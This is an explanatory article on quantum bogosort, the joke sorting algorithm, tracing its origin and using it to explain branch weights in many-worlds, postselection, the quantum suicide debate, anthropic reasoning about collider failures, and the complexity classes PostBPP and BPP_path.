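# Quantum bogosort: the joke algorithm that sorts a list by destroying universes

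## The algorithm and the ideas it borrows

Quantum bogosort is a hypothetical sorting algorithm and an old joke among programmers. It shuffles a list using quantum randomness, then destroys the universe if the list is out of order. The joke combines bogosort, a deliberately terrible method that shuffles a list repeatedly until it happens to be in order, with the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum process happens in some universe. If that interpretation is correct, the list comes out sorted in one universe, and only that universe survives.

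Nobody can run the algorithm as described, but its method of guessing at random, testing the guess and removing the failures also appears in serious work. Philosophers of physics know it from the quantum suicide thought experiment, in which a quantum event determines whether an observer lives. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson studied a form of it called "anthropic computing". Without the destruction, the method gives PostBQP, a standard class of problems in complexity theory.

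### The joke and its origin

The best-known version of quantum bogosort is in the *bogo-sort* entry of the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang that dates from the 1970s. After describing ordinary bogosort, the entry gives a "spectacular variant" with two steps. Step 1 is to permute the array (the list as stored in memory) randomly using a quantum process. Step 2 is to destroy the universe if the array is not sorted. The entry adds that "implementation of step 2 is left as an exercise for the reader," in the style of mathematics textbooks.

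It is not known who first thought of the joke. The Jargon File entry has only the phrase "has been proposed" and gives no name. The joke dates from 24 September 1999 at the latest, because version 4.1.5 of the Jargon File, which has that date, contains it. That version gave the running time as "constant time", which doesn't depend on the length of the list. By version 4.3.1, dated 29 June 2001, the entry gave it as "linear time", which grows in proportion to the length of the list. This was apparently a correction, since a parenthesis explained that checking the order takes that long.

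Another version appears on the C2 Wiki, a website where programmers collected notes on their craft. A mirror copy of the page, *Quantum Bogo Sort*, shows no author or date, so it doesn't establish which version came first. *Quantum Bogo Sort* has the same two steps and also claims to run in constant time. It adds that dividing the universe takes no extra work, because the universe divides constantly anyway.

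*Quantum Bogosort*, a package on the JavaScript code library npm, shuffles a list and, if the order is wrong, ends the program instead of the universe. Its stated assumptions include that the many-worlds interpretation is true. Its sample list has eleven numbers, with three 2s and pairs of 3s, 4s and 6s. Of the 39,916,800 ways to shuffle eleven items, 48 put this list in order, so a user who runs the example has a 1 in 831,600 chance of seeing a result. Otherwise the program quits and, unlike in the original algorithm, the user is still there to see that the sort failed.

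### What ordinary bogosort costs

A list of n different items has n! possible orders, where n! (n factorial) is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n. Only one order is correct, so each fair shuffle succeeds with probability 1/n!, and bogosort needs n! shuffles on average. That is 3,628,800 shuffles for 10 items and about 2.4 × 10^18 for 20, which would take a machine making a billion shuffles a second about 77 years. The number of shuffles needed has no upper limit. For all but very short lists, the chance that none of the first n! shuffles works is about 37%.

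Checking the order takes little work by comparison. A program compares neighbouring items from the left and stops at the first pair in the wrong order. It always makes the first comparison, but it makes the second only if the first two items were in order, which happens half the time, and the third only if the first three were, which happens one time in six. It reaches comparison number k with probability 1/k!, so the average number of comparisons per check is about 1 + 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/24 + … = e − 1, or about 1.72. The average total is therefore about (e − 1)n! comparisons, or roughly 6.2 million for 10 items.

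Most of the work in bogosort is shuffling, since every shuffle has to move almost the whole list. In an entry on bogosort for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (2023), Paul Black cites an analysis by Hermann Gruber, Markus Holzer and Oliver Ruepp, who found that the average running time is at least of order n × n!. They put the best case at order n, when the list is already sorted and only needs checking. Quantum bogosort is meant to achieve this best case every time.

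### Many worlds, branch weight and postselection

Quantum theory gives each possible outcome of a measurement a number called an amplitude, and the squared size of that number is the outcome's probability. Many textbooks add that the measurement then "collapses" the possibilities into one, and the others disappear. On the many-worlds interpretation, which the physicist Hugh Everett put forward in 1957, nothing disappears. Every possible outcome happens, each in its own branch of reality, and the branches then go their separate ways with practically no effect on one another. The joke calls a branch a universe. (The explanation in the *bogo-sort* entry is a little muddled here: it has one universe for each way the state can "collapse", although Everett's proposal was to do without collapse. The joke survives the slip.)

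Branches can differ in weight. A branch's weight is its share of the total, given by its squared amplitude, and it equals the ordinary probability of that outcome. A mirror that reflects a photon with probability 0.9 and lets it through with probability 0.1 produces branches of weight 0.9 and 0.1. The C2 Wiki page gives the number of universes as O(n!), meaning it grows like n!. Weight is safer to track than number, because stray atoms and photons keep splitting every branch further and the theory gives no definite count.

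After a fair quantum shuffle of 10 different items, each order has a weight of 1/3,628,800. Step 2, the reader's exercise, must therefore remove about 99.99997% of the total weight. No known process does this. In the equations of quantum theory, the total weight never changes. Even an explosion that wrecked a planet would only rearrange the matter inside a branch, without changing the branch's weight.

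Discarding failures to look only at successes is called postselection. It means keeping only the runs in which a chosen event happened and computing probabilities among those runs. For example, when someone rolls two dice, the chance that the first shows a six is 1/6. Three of the 36 combinations total 11 or more (5 and 6, 6 and 5, 6 and 6), and the first die shows a six in two of them, so keeping only those rolls raises the chance to 2/3. The general rule is to divide the probability that both events happen, here 2/36, by the probability of the event kept, here 3/36.

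Postselection doesn't change the dice. The experimenter throws away 33 rolls in every 36. In practice, getting one result that has probability p takes 1/p attempts on average. Postselecting shuffles on "the list is in order" therefore guarantees a sorted list, but takes n! attempts on average, which is ordinary bogosort. The quantum version shuffles once and destroys the universes where the list is unsorted, along with everybody who would have had to shuffle again. Whether the survivors may ignore those lost branches is disputed, and the quantum suicide thought experiment raises the same question directly.

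### How fast is it?

Even if the universes could be destroyed, the algorithm would not run in constant time by any ordinary accounting. To confirm that n items are in order, a machine must compare every neighbouring pair, which takes n − 1 comparisons. With n − 1 separate comparators it could make them all at once and finish sooner, but the number of comparisons would be the same. The Jargon File's later wording, linear time, is right about the check.

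The shuffle takes linear time if drawing a random number between 1 and n counts as a single step, as programmers usually assume, because it needs n − 1 draws. It takes longer than linear time if each quantum coin toss counts as a step. A toss supplies one random bit, and k bits can distinguish 2^k possibilities, so picking one of the n! possible orders takes about log2(n!) tosses. That is roughly 22 for 10 items and 226 for a deck of 52 cards, and it grows in proportion to n log n, a little faster than n.

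Ordinary sorting by comparison also needs at least log2(n!) comparisons in the worst case, because a sorting program must tell n! starting orders apart and each comparison, having two possible answers, yields at most one bit. That minimum is 22 comparisons for 10 items and 226 for the deck. Merge sort, a standard method that repeatedly merges short sorted lists into longer ones, needs at most 249 for the deck. Peter Høyer, Jan Neerbek and Yaoyun Shi proved in 2001 that quantum sorting also needs a number of comparisons of order n log n, so a real quantum computer can save at most a constant factor.

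Quantum bogosort gets below this limit because it guesses the information that other methods have to gather. The gain is small, since sorting a deck of cards takes 51 comparisons instead of about 249, and the method destroys nearly every universe to achieve it.

### Why the randomness must be quantum

Most computer programs get their random numbers from a pseudorandom generator, a formula that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long, irregular-looking sequence. The same seed always gives the same sequence. Under many worlds, there is a branch for every quantum outcome, but not for every outcome the programmer doesn't know. If the seed comes from, say, the computer's clock, it will be the same in practically every branch, and so will the shuffle. All the branches then hold the list in the same order, almost certainly a wrong one, and step 2 destroys them all.

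Drawing the seed from a quantum source helps only if the seed is long enough. A 32-bit seed has 2^32 possible values, about 4.29 billion, so the generator can produce at most that many orders. Twelve items have 479,001,600 orders, but thirteen have 6,227,020,800, so at least 31% of those can never come up. If the sorted order is one of them, it occurs in no universe, whereas ordinary bogosort with the same flaw would run forever. The npm package assumes, among other conditions, that the function supplying its random numbers uses a quantum mechanical generator.

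### A destroyer that sometimes fails

Machines break, and a machine for destroying universes would presumably be no exception. Suppose that it works properly except that, once in a million times, it fails to go off when it should. That sounds reliable. Yet with 10 items the sorted branches have a weight of 1/3,628,800, or about 0.28 millionths, while the unsorted branches that escape destruction have a weight of about one millionth. The sorted share of what survives is

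0.28 / (0.28 + 1) ≈ 22%.

A survivor will probably find the list unsorted and the destroyer broken. If f is the chance that the destroyer fails, the sorted share of the surviving weight is 1 / (1 + f × (n! − 1)). This share falls to about one half when the destroyer fails once in n! times, so a trustworthy result requires it to fail far less often. With 10 items, the destroyer can fail no more than about once in 360 million times if 99% of the surviving weight is to be sorted.

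| Items | Possible orders | Comparisons to check | Random bits, about | Sorted share of survivors, one failure in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 120 | 4 | 7 | 99.99% |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 9 | 22 | 22% |
| 13 | 6.2 billion | 12 | 33 | 0.016% |
| 52 | 8 × 10^67 | 51 | 226 | about 10^−60 % |

The failure rate has to include everything that could let an unsorted branch survive, such as a power cut before step 2 or a comparator that misreads a pair. For a long list, almost any mundane accident is more probable than a correct shuffle, so after postselection a surviving branch is more likely to contain the accident than a sorted list. Occasionally destroying a sorted branch by mistake does far less harm, because it reduces the total weight of the surviving branches but hardly changes what observers in them find.

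Backup destroyers would help if their failures were independent. Two destroyers that each fail once in a million attempts would both fail once in a trillion, which is rare enough for sorting 10 items. Twelve would be enough for a deck of cards. The calculation would not hold if the destroyers shared a power supply or relied on the same faulty check.

### The "stable" version, and problems worth the trouble

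The C2 Wiki page describes one technical defect in quantum bogosort, which is that it is not stable. A stable sort keeps items that count as equal in their original order, so if a list of people is already in first-name order, sorting it by surname leaves the Smiths in first-name order. A random shuffle doesn't guarantee this. The page's remedy is to use the quantum randomiser to generate program code instead of shuffling the list, and to destroy the universe if the code is not a stable quantum bogosort. Every remaining universe then has a program that is.

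A duller repair is to number the items beforehand and break ties by number. For the eleven-number sample list, only one of the 48 acceptable shuffles would then pass. The page's remedy is funnier, but it breaks the testing step, which has to determine whether to destroy the universe. Checking a list takes one pass, but no general procedure can check whether an arbitrary program does what it should on every possible input, as Alan Turing's work on the halting problem in the 1930s implies.

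The recipe requires a quick and certain test. Problems in the class NP have one, because their proposed solutions can be checked quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. P is the class of problems whose solutions can also be found quickly. Sorting is in P, so it doesn't need a method that destroys universes.

Satisfiability, or SAT, is a better candidate. The task is to decide whether some setting of true/false variables makes a given logical formula true. For "(A or B) and (not A or C)", setting A and C to true works, which is easy to check. But n variables have 2^n settings, more than 10^30 for a hundred variables, and no known method finds the answer quickly for every formula. SAT is also one of the hardest problems in NP, meaning that a fast method for it would yield a fast method for all the others. The joke algorithm works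 the same way on SAT as on sorting. It sets each variable by tossing a quantum coin, checks the formula, and destroys the universe if the formula is false.

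## Quantum suicide: may a survivor ignore the branches that ended?

In the quantum suicide thought experiment, an observer takes the place of Schrödinger's cat in a closed box, where the decay of an atom determines whether the observer lives or dies. On the many-worlds interpretation, the observer survives in one branch and dies in another, and only the survivor can look back on the event. Some people have concluded that the observer should therefore be certain of surviving. Quantum immortality extends this conclusion to every danger and illness a person faces.

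This is an idealized puzzle about probability, and it gives nobody a reason to act. The argument requires a death that nobody could notice and that never leaves an injured survivor, and real deaths aren't like that. Even then, many of the best-known defenders of many worlds reject the conclusion. In every branch where the person dies, other people lose someone they love. Mallah (2009), in *Many-Worlds Interpretations Can Not Imply 'Quantum Immortality'*, calls the reasoning a dangerous mistake. Even Turchin (2018), who is sympathetic to quantum immortality, says in *Forever and Again* that it is no argument for suicide and is a strong argument against it.

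### Where the idea came from

The physicist Euan Squires described the thought experiment in 1986. The roboticist Hans Moravec published a version in 1987 and Bruno Marchal another in 1988, apparently independently. The idea may be older, since Mallah says Everett believed in quantum immortality, possibly as early as 1957, but did not publicize it. Everett's biographers disagree about this.

The physicist Max Tegmark made the thought experiment widely known in *The Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (1997). The philosopher David Lewis discussed it in a lecture in June 2001, a few months before his death, and the text appeared in 2004. Lewis had held the central idea for about forty years. The University of Manchester's *David Lewis and Science Fiction* quotes a letter of his: "One surviving branch is good enough. Who needs two?"

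### Bystanders, and a universe without any

Tegmark imagined ten rounds, each with an even chance of death. If there is only one world, the chance of surviving all ten is 1/1,024, or about 0.1%. If many worlds is true, some branch is certain to contain a survivor. Tegmark argued that this survivor could reject single-world theories with 99.9% confidence.

The survivor could not convince anyone else, however. In branches with 1,023/1,024 of the final weight, a bystander has seen the observer die. In the remaining branch, a bystander has seen the observer survive, which was very unlikely but equally so under either theory, because the bystander would have been there to watch whatever happened.

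Quantum bogosort leaves no bystanders to report a failure, because step 2 destroys the whole universe. Everyone who remains has the same evidence, a sorted list. Their agreement makes their reasoning look safer than it is, because the destroyed branches carried nearly all the weight and contained everyone who could have disagreed.

### Should the observer expect to survive?

O'Brien (2025), in *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, separates the question of whether the observer should expect to survive from the question of whether an observer who has survived should count that as evidence for many worlds. A person could answer no to the first and yes to the second.

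The argument for expecting survival begins with a point by David Lewis, quoted in the blog post *Expecting Immortality* (2007), that nobody should expect the experience of being dead "because there is no such experience". The observer should therefore disregard the branches that end in death and divide all expectation among the others. The philosopher Peter J. Lewis had expressed this step in numbers in 2000. The surviving branch has a weight of 0.5, but it is the only one in which the observer has a future, so its share must be rescaled to 0.5/0.5 = 1, which is postselection done in advance. Peter Lewis, a critic of many worlds, offered this as an absurd consequence of the theory.

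The philosopher David Papineau, in *Why you don't want to get in the box with Schrödinger's cat* (2003), replied that it isn't a consequence. Both were discussing the "many minds" interpretation, a close relative of many worlds. Papineau compared two rules for making choices. Under the first, people count only the outcomes that some future self will experience. Under the second, they count every outcome in proportion to its weight, including those they won't experience. The second rule gives the same advice as ordinary thinking, so an even chance of death is as bad as ever. Papineau found no good reason to prefer the first.

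One possible reason to ignore these branches is that only experiences have value, so a branch without any doesn't matter. Papineau answers that people can sensibly care about things they will never experience, such as whether a secret garden goes on flourishing after their death. Besides, if a future is valuable for the experiences in it, a future without them is worth less. Since nobody experiences being dead in a single universe either, the argument for ignoring the branches would also imply that deadly risks there have no downside, which people don't believe.

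Papineau calls the rescaling step "premature renormalization". A survivor can later be 100% sure of having survived, but that doesn't determine what they should have expected beforehand. Similarly, someone about to roll two dice should still give a six a probability of 1/6, even if sixes are more common among the high rolls kept afterwards.

Papineau allows one exception. If a branch existed only where some mind experienced it, there would be no branches without observers to worry about. Papineau notes that, on this view, an action that would probably destroy all sentient life would seem to carry no danger, which is a troubling implication. Quantum bogosort appears to meet the condition, since step 2 is supposed to delete the branch itself. But the unsorted branches exist, with people in them, until step 2 runs, and those people have as much to lose as anyone else.

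O'Brien describes two other defenders of many worlds who reach Papineau's conclusion by different routes. In *The Emergent Multiverse* (2012), the philosopher David Wallace derives from axioms of rational choice that people should weigh branches by their squared amplitudes. He sees no good reason to make an exception for death, though he admits that his objections are not a conclusive refutation. The physicist Sean Carroll argues in *Something Deeply Hidden* (2019) that a person's future selves are separate people once they have branched. A self who loses a dollar on a bet isn't comforted because another has won a million, and likewise a survivor doesn't make up for the one who dies. Tegmark has since abandoned the view that the observer should expect to survive.

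O'Brien thinks the two sides are answering different questions. "What should I expect to happen?" has the ordinary answer, given by the weights. "In which future should I expect to find myself?" assumes that I have a future self, so only surviving branches are relevant. This seems right, though it makes the "yes" answer much weaker than it first appeared. Every survivor will have survived, but O'Brien agrees that the dispute is over whether that should guide anyone's choices.

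According to O'Brien, anyone who says that expecting survival is objectively wrong must accept either a hidden fact about which future person the observer already is, or an objective rule that rational people must value all their branches. Carroll, Wallace and Papineau like to assume as little as possible beyond physics, so neither option should appeal to them. O'Brien concludes that without one or the other, there is no objective fact about whether expecting survival is wrong.

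They could accept that and lose very little. Someone who minds being dead in branches that carry half the total weight already has a reason to avoid quantum suicide, and doesn't need an axiom to show that everyone else must mind too.

O'Brien tries to break the tie with a story similar to the joke. Physicists discover that the world's fusion reactors should be setting off vacuum decay, a collapse of empty space to a lower energy that spreads at the speed of light and kills everyone without warning. By their theory humanity should be gone within five minutes, yet the reactors have been running for more than twenty years. O'Brien expects that people there would gradually stop being afraid and come to expect survival, and counts this in favour of that attitude.

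The problem is that the story follows only the branches where people survive. O'Brien considers the objection that its characters are freak observers, and suggests that we may be the ones who lack the relevant experience. But calm would spread among the survivors whether or not it was justified, because everyone the reactors killed is missing from those branches.

O'Brien also limits the argument to cases where the observer dies at the moment of branching. The philosopher Charles Sebens argues that any delay, even one too short for a thought, restores the ordinary odds, because during the delay several copies of the observer exist and only one of them will live. Quantum bogosort has such a delay, since the computer must check the list after shuffling it. If the observers have branched by then, each should give the list only the ordinary, tiny chance of being in order. O'Brien replies that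 there may not always be a definite fact about whether observers have branched yet.

### What the surviving branches are like

David Lewis did not find the prospect of quantum immortality comforting, because a person who must expect to survive everything should not expect to stay in good health. *Many worlds*, a post on the linguist Kai von Fintel's website, quotes Lewis's prediction of "cumulative deterioration that stops just short of death".

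The reasoning is ordinary postselection. Suppose that an illness kills the patient in branches with 99% of the weight, leaves the patient gravely ill in 0.9%, and ends in full recovery in 0.1%. Grave illness then accounts for 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1) = 90% of the surviving weight. As with the unreliable universe destroyer, discarding the most common outcome leaves mostly the next most common one, which may not be the desired outcome.

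Tegmark rejected this picture because dying is usually gradual. A person whose awareness fades slowly never reaches a sharp division between branches with an observer and branches without one. If so, the argument for certain survival doesn't apply to most real deaths. Lewis thought the prospect was a reason to hope the many-worlds interpretation is false but, as Papineau reports, not a reason to believe it is false.

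### Is survival evidence for many worlds?

After ten rounds, Tegmark's survivor compares a 1/1,024 chance of surviving under a single-world theory with certain survival under many worlds. In *David Lewis and Schrödinger's Cat* (2004), Papineau defended many worlds against Lewis but, as O'Brien explains, rejected this comparison as evidence for it. The survivor has learned "I survived", which is more specific than "somebody survived", and Papineau holds that many worlds makes "I survived" no more likely than any other theory does.

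O'Brien argues that this reply has consequences for fine-tuning, the apparent fact that the constants of physics lie in the narrow range that permits life. A popular explanation is that many universes exist with different constants, and observers can only find themselves in one that permits life. The philosopher Roger White objected in 2000 that the other universes don't make it more likely that *this* universe permits life. White's objection has the same form as Papineau's, so O'Brien thinks either both succeed or both fail. Yet Wallace, Carroll and Papineau have all indicated that they find the many-universes explanation viable.

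The reply also depends on what "I" means. When the rounds are over, only one branch contains a living observer. If a person is just a chain of memories and other psychological connections, as the philosopher Derek Parfit held, then a survivor who thinks "I am the survivor" learns only that the survivor is the survivor. O'Brien says that for this thought to be informative, Papineau needs something like an earlier theory of David Lewis's, in which two exactly similar people existed all along and the survivor finds out which one he or she was. No observation could tell the two apart beforehand. Carroll has said that personhood is a matter of psychological continuity and not "some mystical essence".

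Papineau's defenders can accept White's objection and give up the many-universes explanation of fine-tuning, which O'Brien considers tenable. They can also point out that the observer existed before the experiment and may take that for granted, whereas nobody existed before the constants were set. O'Brien answers that this still assumes the person before the experiment is strictly identical to the person after it.

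Another response, which doesn't rely on hidden identities, treats each branch as a place where the observer might be, with a prior probability equal to the branch's weight. The surviving branch then has a probability of 1/1,024 on many worlds, the same as the chance of survival on a single-world theory, so surviving favours neither. But this requires counting an empty branch as a place where the observer might have been, although nobody could ever find themselves there, and the two sides disagree about whether to count it.

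### The collider that kept not working

In September 2008 a mechanical failure damaged the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, soon after it was switched on. Some people had feared that its collisions would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Others then suggested, not always seriously, that the failure was no accident, because nobody would be around to discuss it if the machine had worked. This is anthropic reasoning, which draws conclusions from the fact that one exists to observe anything. In *How Many LHC Failures Is Too Many?*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) asked how many failures it would take before readers considered such an explanation.

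A commenter, Z. M. Davis, worked out an answer. Suppose the odds are a billion to one against the collider being a planet-killer, and a safe collider has a one in five chance of failing. If the collider is dangerous, survivors are practically certain to see it fail, because they would die if it worked. Each failure therefore makes the dangerous hypothesis five times more likely relative to the safe one. Thirteen failures multiply the odds by about 1.22 billion, which brings them to roughly even.

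The commenters simon and Benja Fallenstein objected that the failures shouldn't change the odds at all, because a magnet doesn't break more often if the collisions would have been deadly. The chance of each failure is one in five either way, so thirteen in a row are equally unlikely under both hypotheses.

| After 13 attempts | If the collider is dangerous | If it is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of branches with 13 failures | 0.8 billionths | 0.8 billionths |
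| What happens in the other branches | Everyone dies | Life goes on |
| Share of surviving weight with 13 failures | 100% | 0.8 billionths |

Davis's estimate uses the last row of the table, which omits the branches that ended, so it assumes from the start that a survivor may ignore them. The objectors use the first row. The estimate also leaves out the evidence that survival itself provides. Thirteen attempts on a dangerous collider would leave survivors in only 0.8 billionths of the weight, while a safe one would spare everybody. Being alive therefore lowers the odds that the collider is dangerous by a factor of 1.22 billion. The thirteen failures then raise those odds by the same factor, returning them to a billion to one against.

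Fallenstein compared the situation to a prison with 10,000 inmates, where each morning the guards take away a random nine-tenths of those remaining. After four mornings one prisoner is left. That prisoner had a 1 in 10,000 chance of remaining whether the guards were freeing the others or killing them, so the prisoner cannot tell from still being there what happened to them. Fallenstein also suggested assigning probabilities first to places in the branching universe rather than to observers, much like the response open to Papineau's side.

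Yudkowsky defended a version of Davis's step. He assumed survival under both hypotheses and asked what a typical observer would see under each, but he admitted that he knew this approach was wrong and had no better one. The economist Robin Hanson sided with simon and Fallenstein. Others pointed out that sabotage would be a better explanation than doomsday long before the thirteenth failure. The collider produced its first collisions in 2009 without destroying the Earth.

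Yudkowsky had also asked whether, after 100 failures, people should keep the collider ready and try to fire it only after a disaster such as nuclear terrorism, so that survivors would find themselves in branches without disasters. In reply, a commenter, Yvain, imagined ten branches, with a terrorist attack only in the tenth. A week after the attack, CERN fires the collider and destroys that branch. This doesn't help the people in the other nine, who were never going to be attacked, and it kills the people in the tenth who survived the attack.

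Quantum bogosort came up in the same thread. A commenter called Nominull thought the anthropic principle "too clever for its own good" and mocked people who use it as people who think they can sort a list this way. Another commenter, db, replied, "Maybe it's stupid and evil, but what stops it from actually working?"

By Yvain's argument, destroying the other branches does nothing to improve the list in the branch where the shuffle succeeds, because that list is already in order before step 2 begins. About two years later, a commenter called wedrifid added that the method would be rational for people who don't care about their "quantum measure", the weight of the branches in which they go on living. He called those values insane and suggested the name "Quantum Sour Grapes" for the strategy. People who do care about their measure can use merge sort, which sorts ten items with at most 25 comparisons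 and doesn't destroy any branches.

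## Solving hard puzzles by surviving only the right guess

Merge sort makes quantum bogosort pointless for lists, but nobody knows a similarly fast algorithm for satisfiability (SAT). SAT is one of thousands of problems, including forms of packing boxes and planning delivery routes, that computer scientists call NP-complete, meaning they are the hardest in NP. If destroying every universe with a wrong guess really worked, it would be useful for these problems.

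### Anthropic computing

Aaronson's 2005 survey, *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality*, examines physical processes proposed for solving NP-complete problems, including soap bubbles, protein folding and time travel. The last proposal works like quantum bogosort, except that a wrong guess kills the user instead of destroying the universe. The user picks random values for a formula's variables and survives only if they make the formula true, so any survivor has found a solution. If the many-worlds interpretation is correct and the formula has a solution, the user survives in at least one branch.

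Aaronson introduced the name "anthropic computing" for any model of computation in which the user's chance of existing may depend on the computer's output. He wasn't recommending it, and he later used it as evidence against a way of reasoning. He also pointed out that it is oddly hard to define, because computer science normally treats the user as an outsider who asks a question and later reads the answer, while here the user may have to count as part of the computer.

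The survey opens with a passage from *Quarantine*, a science fiction novel by Greg Egan. The novel was published in 1992, seven years before the earliest dated version of the joke. In the passage, a computer "smears" into an astronomical number of parallel versions, and the user only has to "choose the version that happened to find the needle in the mathematical haystack". The user picks the outcome of the collapse, so nobody has to die. Quantum theory doesn't allow that choice, and anthropic computing is meant to get the same result by leaving no observers in the other branches.

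### Formulas with no solution

Every list has a sorted order, so quantum bogosort always spares at least one universe. But a logical formula may have no solution. For example, "A and not A" is false whether A is true or false, so the procedure destroys every universe, and no one is left to learn that the formula has no solution.

Aaronson's fix is to do nothing with probability 2^(−2n), where n is the number of variables. The user could first toss 2n quantum coins and stop if they all land heads. For 10 variables, that means 20 tosses and a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of stopping. In *PHYS771 Lecture 17*, he describes the same fix as a dummy solution that the user picks very rarely and that always passes the test.

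| Formula with 10 variables | One solution | No solution |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of branches where the guess is right | 977 millionths | 0 |
| Weight of branches where nothing was done | 0.95 millionths | 0.95 millionths |
| Share of surviving weight where nothing was done | 0.1% | 100% |

If the formula has one solution, a survivor has only about a 0.1% chance of finding that nothing was done. If it has no solution, every survivor finds this. A survivor who sees 20 heads can therefore conclude that the formula almost certainly has no solution. This requires the chance of doing nothing to be far below 2^(−n), the chance of guessing the one solution. If the two chances were equal, survivors would find that nothing was done about half the time even when a solution existed.

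An unreliable destroyer is a problem here too. With 100 variables, the repair needs a probability of about 6 × 10^−61, so almost everyone who survived would do so because the destroyer malfunctioned, whether or not the formula had a solution.

A survivor can be more certain of a solution than of the conclusion that none exists. A solution can be checked in the ordinary way, without any theory about survival, but the conclusion that there is none relies entirely on the last row of the table, which leaves out the branches that ended. The second row is the same in both columns because the 20 coins don't depend on the formula. Anyone who compares total weights, as the objectors did in the collider debate, would therefore say that 20 heads in a row are no evidence about the formula.

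### What free postselection can compute

Complexity theorists avoid this dispute by making postselection part of a definition. BPP is the class of problems that an ordinary randomized computer can solve quickly, with at least a 2/3 chance of the right answer on every input. The exact fraction hardly matters, because repeating the program and taking a majority vote can make errors arbitrarily rare. PostBPP adds postselection. The program may discard some of its runs, and only the remaining runs have to be right at least 2/3 of the time, however rare they are. Some runs must remain, which is why SAT needs the repair. With it, at least 99.9% of the remaining runs for a 10-variable formula give the right answer, and the share rises with the number of variables. PostBPP therefore contains SAT, and with it all of NP.

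Yenjo Han, Lane Hemaspaandra and Thomas Thierauf had already defined the same class differently in 1997, calling it BPP_path. A program's coin tosses form a tree. Each toss splits a path in two, and each path ends in "yes" or "no". Normally a path loses half its probability at every toss, so long paths count for less. BPP_path has no void runs. It counts every path once, whatever its length, and requires 2/3 of the paths to be right.

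Aaronson explains in his lecture why the two definitions agree. To imitate postselection, a program can toss extra coins on the paths it is meant to keep. With 10 variables, the first 10 tosses give 1,024 paths, one for each setting. If the setting fails, the program answers "no" and stops. If it works, the program tosses 20 more coins, ignores the results and answers "yes", which turns one path into 1,048,576. If only one setting works, these paths outnumber the 1,023 failures by about a thousand to one. If there is no solution, all 1,024 paths end in "no".

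For the other direction, a program with free postselection pads every short path with extra coin tosses until all the paths are equally long. It then keeps only the runs in which every padding toss came up heads. Each original path survives as one long path, so they all count equally.

BPP_path is probably larger than NP. Swapping "yes" and "no" never takes a problem out of the class, so it also includes the problem of recognizing formulas with no solution, and nobody knows whether every such formula has a short proof that it has none. BPP_path lies inside the polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes above NP, each allowing one more alternation of "there is" and "for every" in the question. A randomized computer that got instant answers to NP questions could solve everything in BPP_path. If P equals NP, the hierarchy collapses into P, and postselection doesn't expand what an ordinary computer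 can solve efficiently. A quantum computer with postselection appears to be much stronger.

### Two comic proofs that P equals NP

In *Schrödinger's SAT*, Melody Horn applies quantum bogosort to formulas and concludes that SAT takes linear time and therefore that P = NP. The paper is listed under "Astrophysics" in the 2022 proceedings of SIGBOVIK, a spoof computer science conference.

Horn leaves out the repair, apparently on purpose, and invites "sufficiently bored or curious readers" to run the algorithm on "x and not x", which would destroy every universe. In a footnote, Horn cheerfully dismisses the difference between finding a solution and deciding whether one exists. The algorithm can't do the latter because it has no way to return "no".

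Baumann and Rolandi (2026), in *Quantum Suicide in Many-Worlds Implies P=NP*, present a "totally serious" algorithm dated 1 April. They write it as a quantum circuit:

1. The circuit puts n quantum bits into an equal combination of all 2^n possible settings.
2. A checking circuit sets one additional bit to 1 if the setting is a solution and leaves it at 0 otherwise.
3. If that bit is 0, a "doomsday channel" kills every observer in the universe.
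4. Any remaining observers read the solution from the first n bits.

The doomsday channel covers everyone so that no bystander is left to contradict the survivors, as in quantum bogosort. Baumann and Rolandi considered destroying the rest of the universe too, but thought this would make the machine "too powerful and unrealistic". Their circuit assumes that exactly one solution exists and, like Horn's algorithm, has no fallback if its assumption fails.

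The paper also contains an arithmetic slip. It gives each setting an amplitude of 1/2^n, but the squares of the amplitudes must add up to 1, so the right value is 2^(−n/2). For 10 variables, that is 1/32. Its square is 1/1,024, so the 1,024 settings have a total weight of 1. With the printed amplitude, the total would be 1/1,024. The slip doesn't affect the argument, because the final state in the paper has the right weights.

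Neither paper shows that P = NP. Both algorithms rely on postselection, discarding failed runs without counting them toward the running time, which P does not allow. At most, they illustrate that NP lies inside BPP_path, which is true whether or not P equals NP. Baumann and Rolandi write that the survivors' agreement would be "indistinguishable, to them," from P = NP. But the survivors could tell the difference by switching off the doomsday channel and running the circuit again, because the guesses would then fail at the usual rate.

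Baumann and Rolandi admit that their method only moves the exponential growth "from runtime to body count". If a 10-variable formula has one solution, trying the settings one by one takes about 512 checks on average. Their method takes one check but ends all life in branches that hold 1,023/1,024 of the total weight. Each extra variable doubles the time of the one-by-one search and halves the weight of the branches where life survives under their method.

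Whether P equals NP was still an open question at the end of November 2026. Basu and Sabin (2026) reported in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* that most computer scientists believe P and NP are different. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his own confidence that they differ at 96%. He had lowered it from 97% to 95% after the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, a standard form of SAT, needs time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. He then raised it to 96% after a related conjecture in algebra was proved.

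Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives one of the methods that refuted the hypothesis. Its running time grows more slowly than any exponential, but this is far from putting SAT in P. It has no practical effect either, to judge by a similar algorithm from OpenAI. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's method tries every setting unless the formula has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits.

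### The argument in reverse

Aaronson suggests in the 2005 survey that the difficulty of NP-complete problems might one day be considered a principle of physics, like the second law of thermodynamics. His "NP Hardness Assumption" is, roughly, that no physical procedure can solve these problems efficiently.

His evidence is a series of promising methods that fall short. He tested soap bubbles with glass plates and a tub of soapy water, and they often settled on wrong answers. Relativity seems to let a traveller leave a computer running and return at high speed to collect the result, but reaching the necessary speed takes too much energy. A quantum computer can hold every setting of the variables at once, but a measurement shows only one of them. Quantum theory is also linear, which prevents the branch with the solution from passing it to the others. A quantum search that only proposes settings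 and tests them still needs about 2^(n/2) steps for n variables, or about 10^15 steps for 100 variables.

Anthropic computing doesn't get the solution to the other branches either. It removes the people there who needed it.

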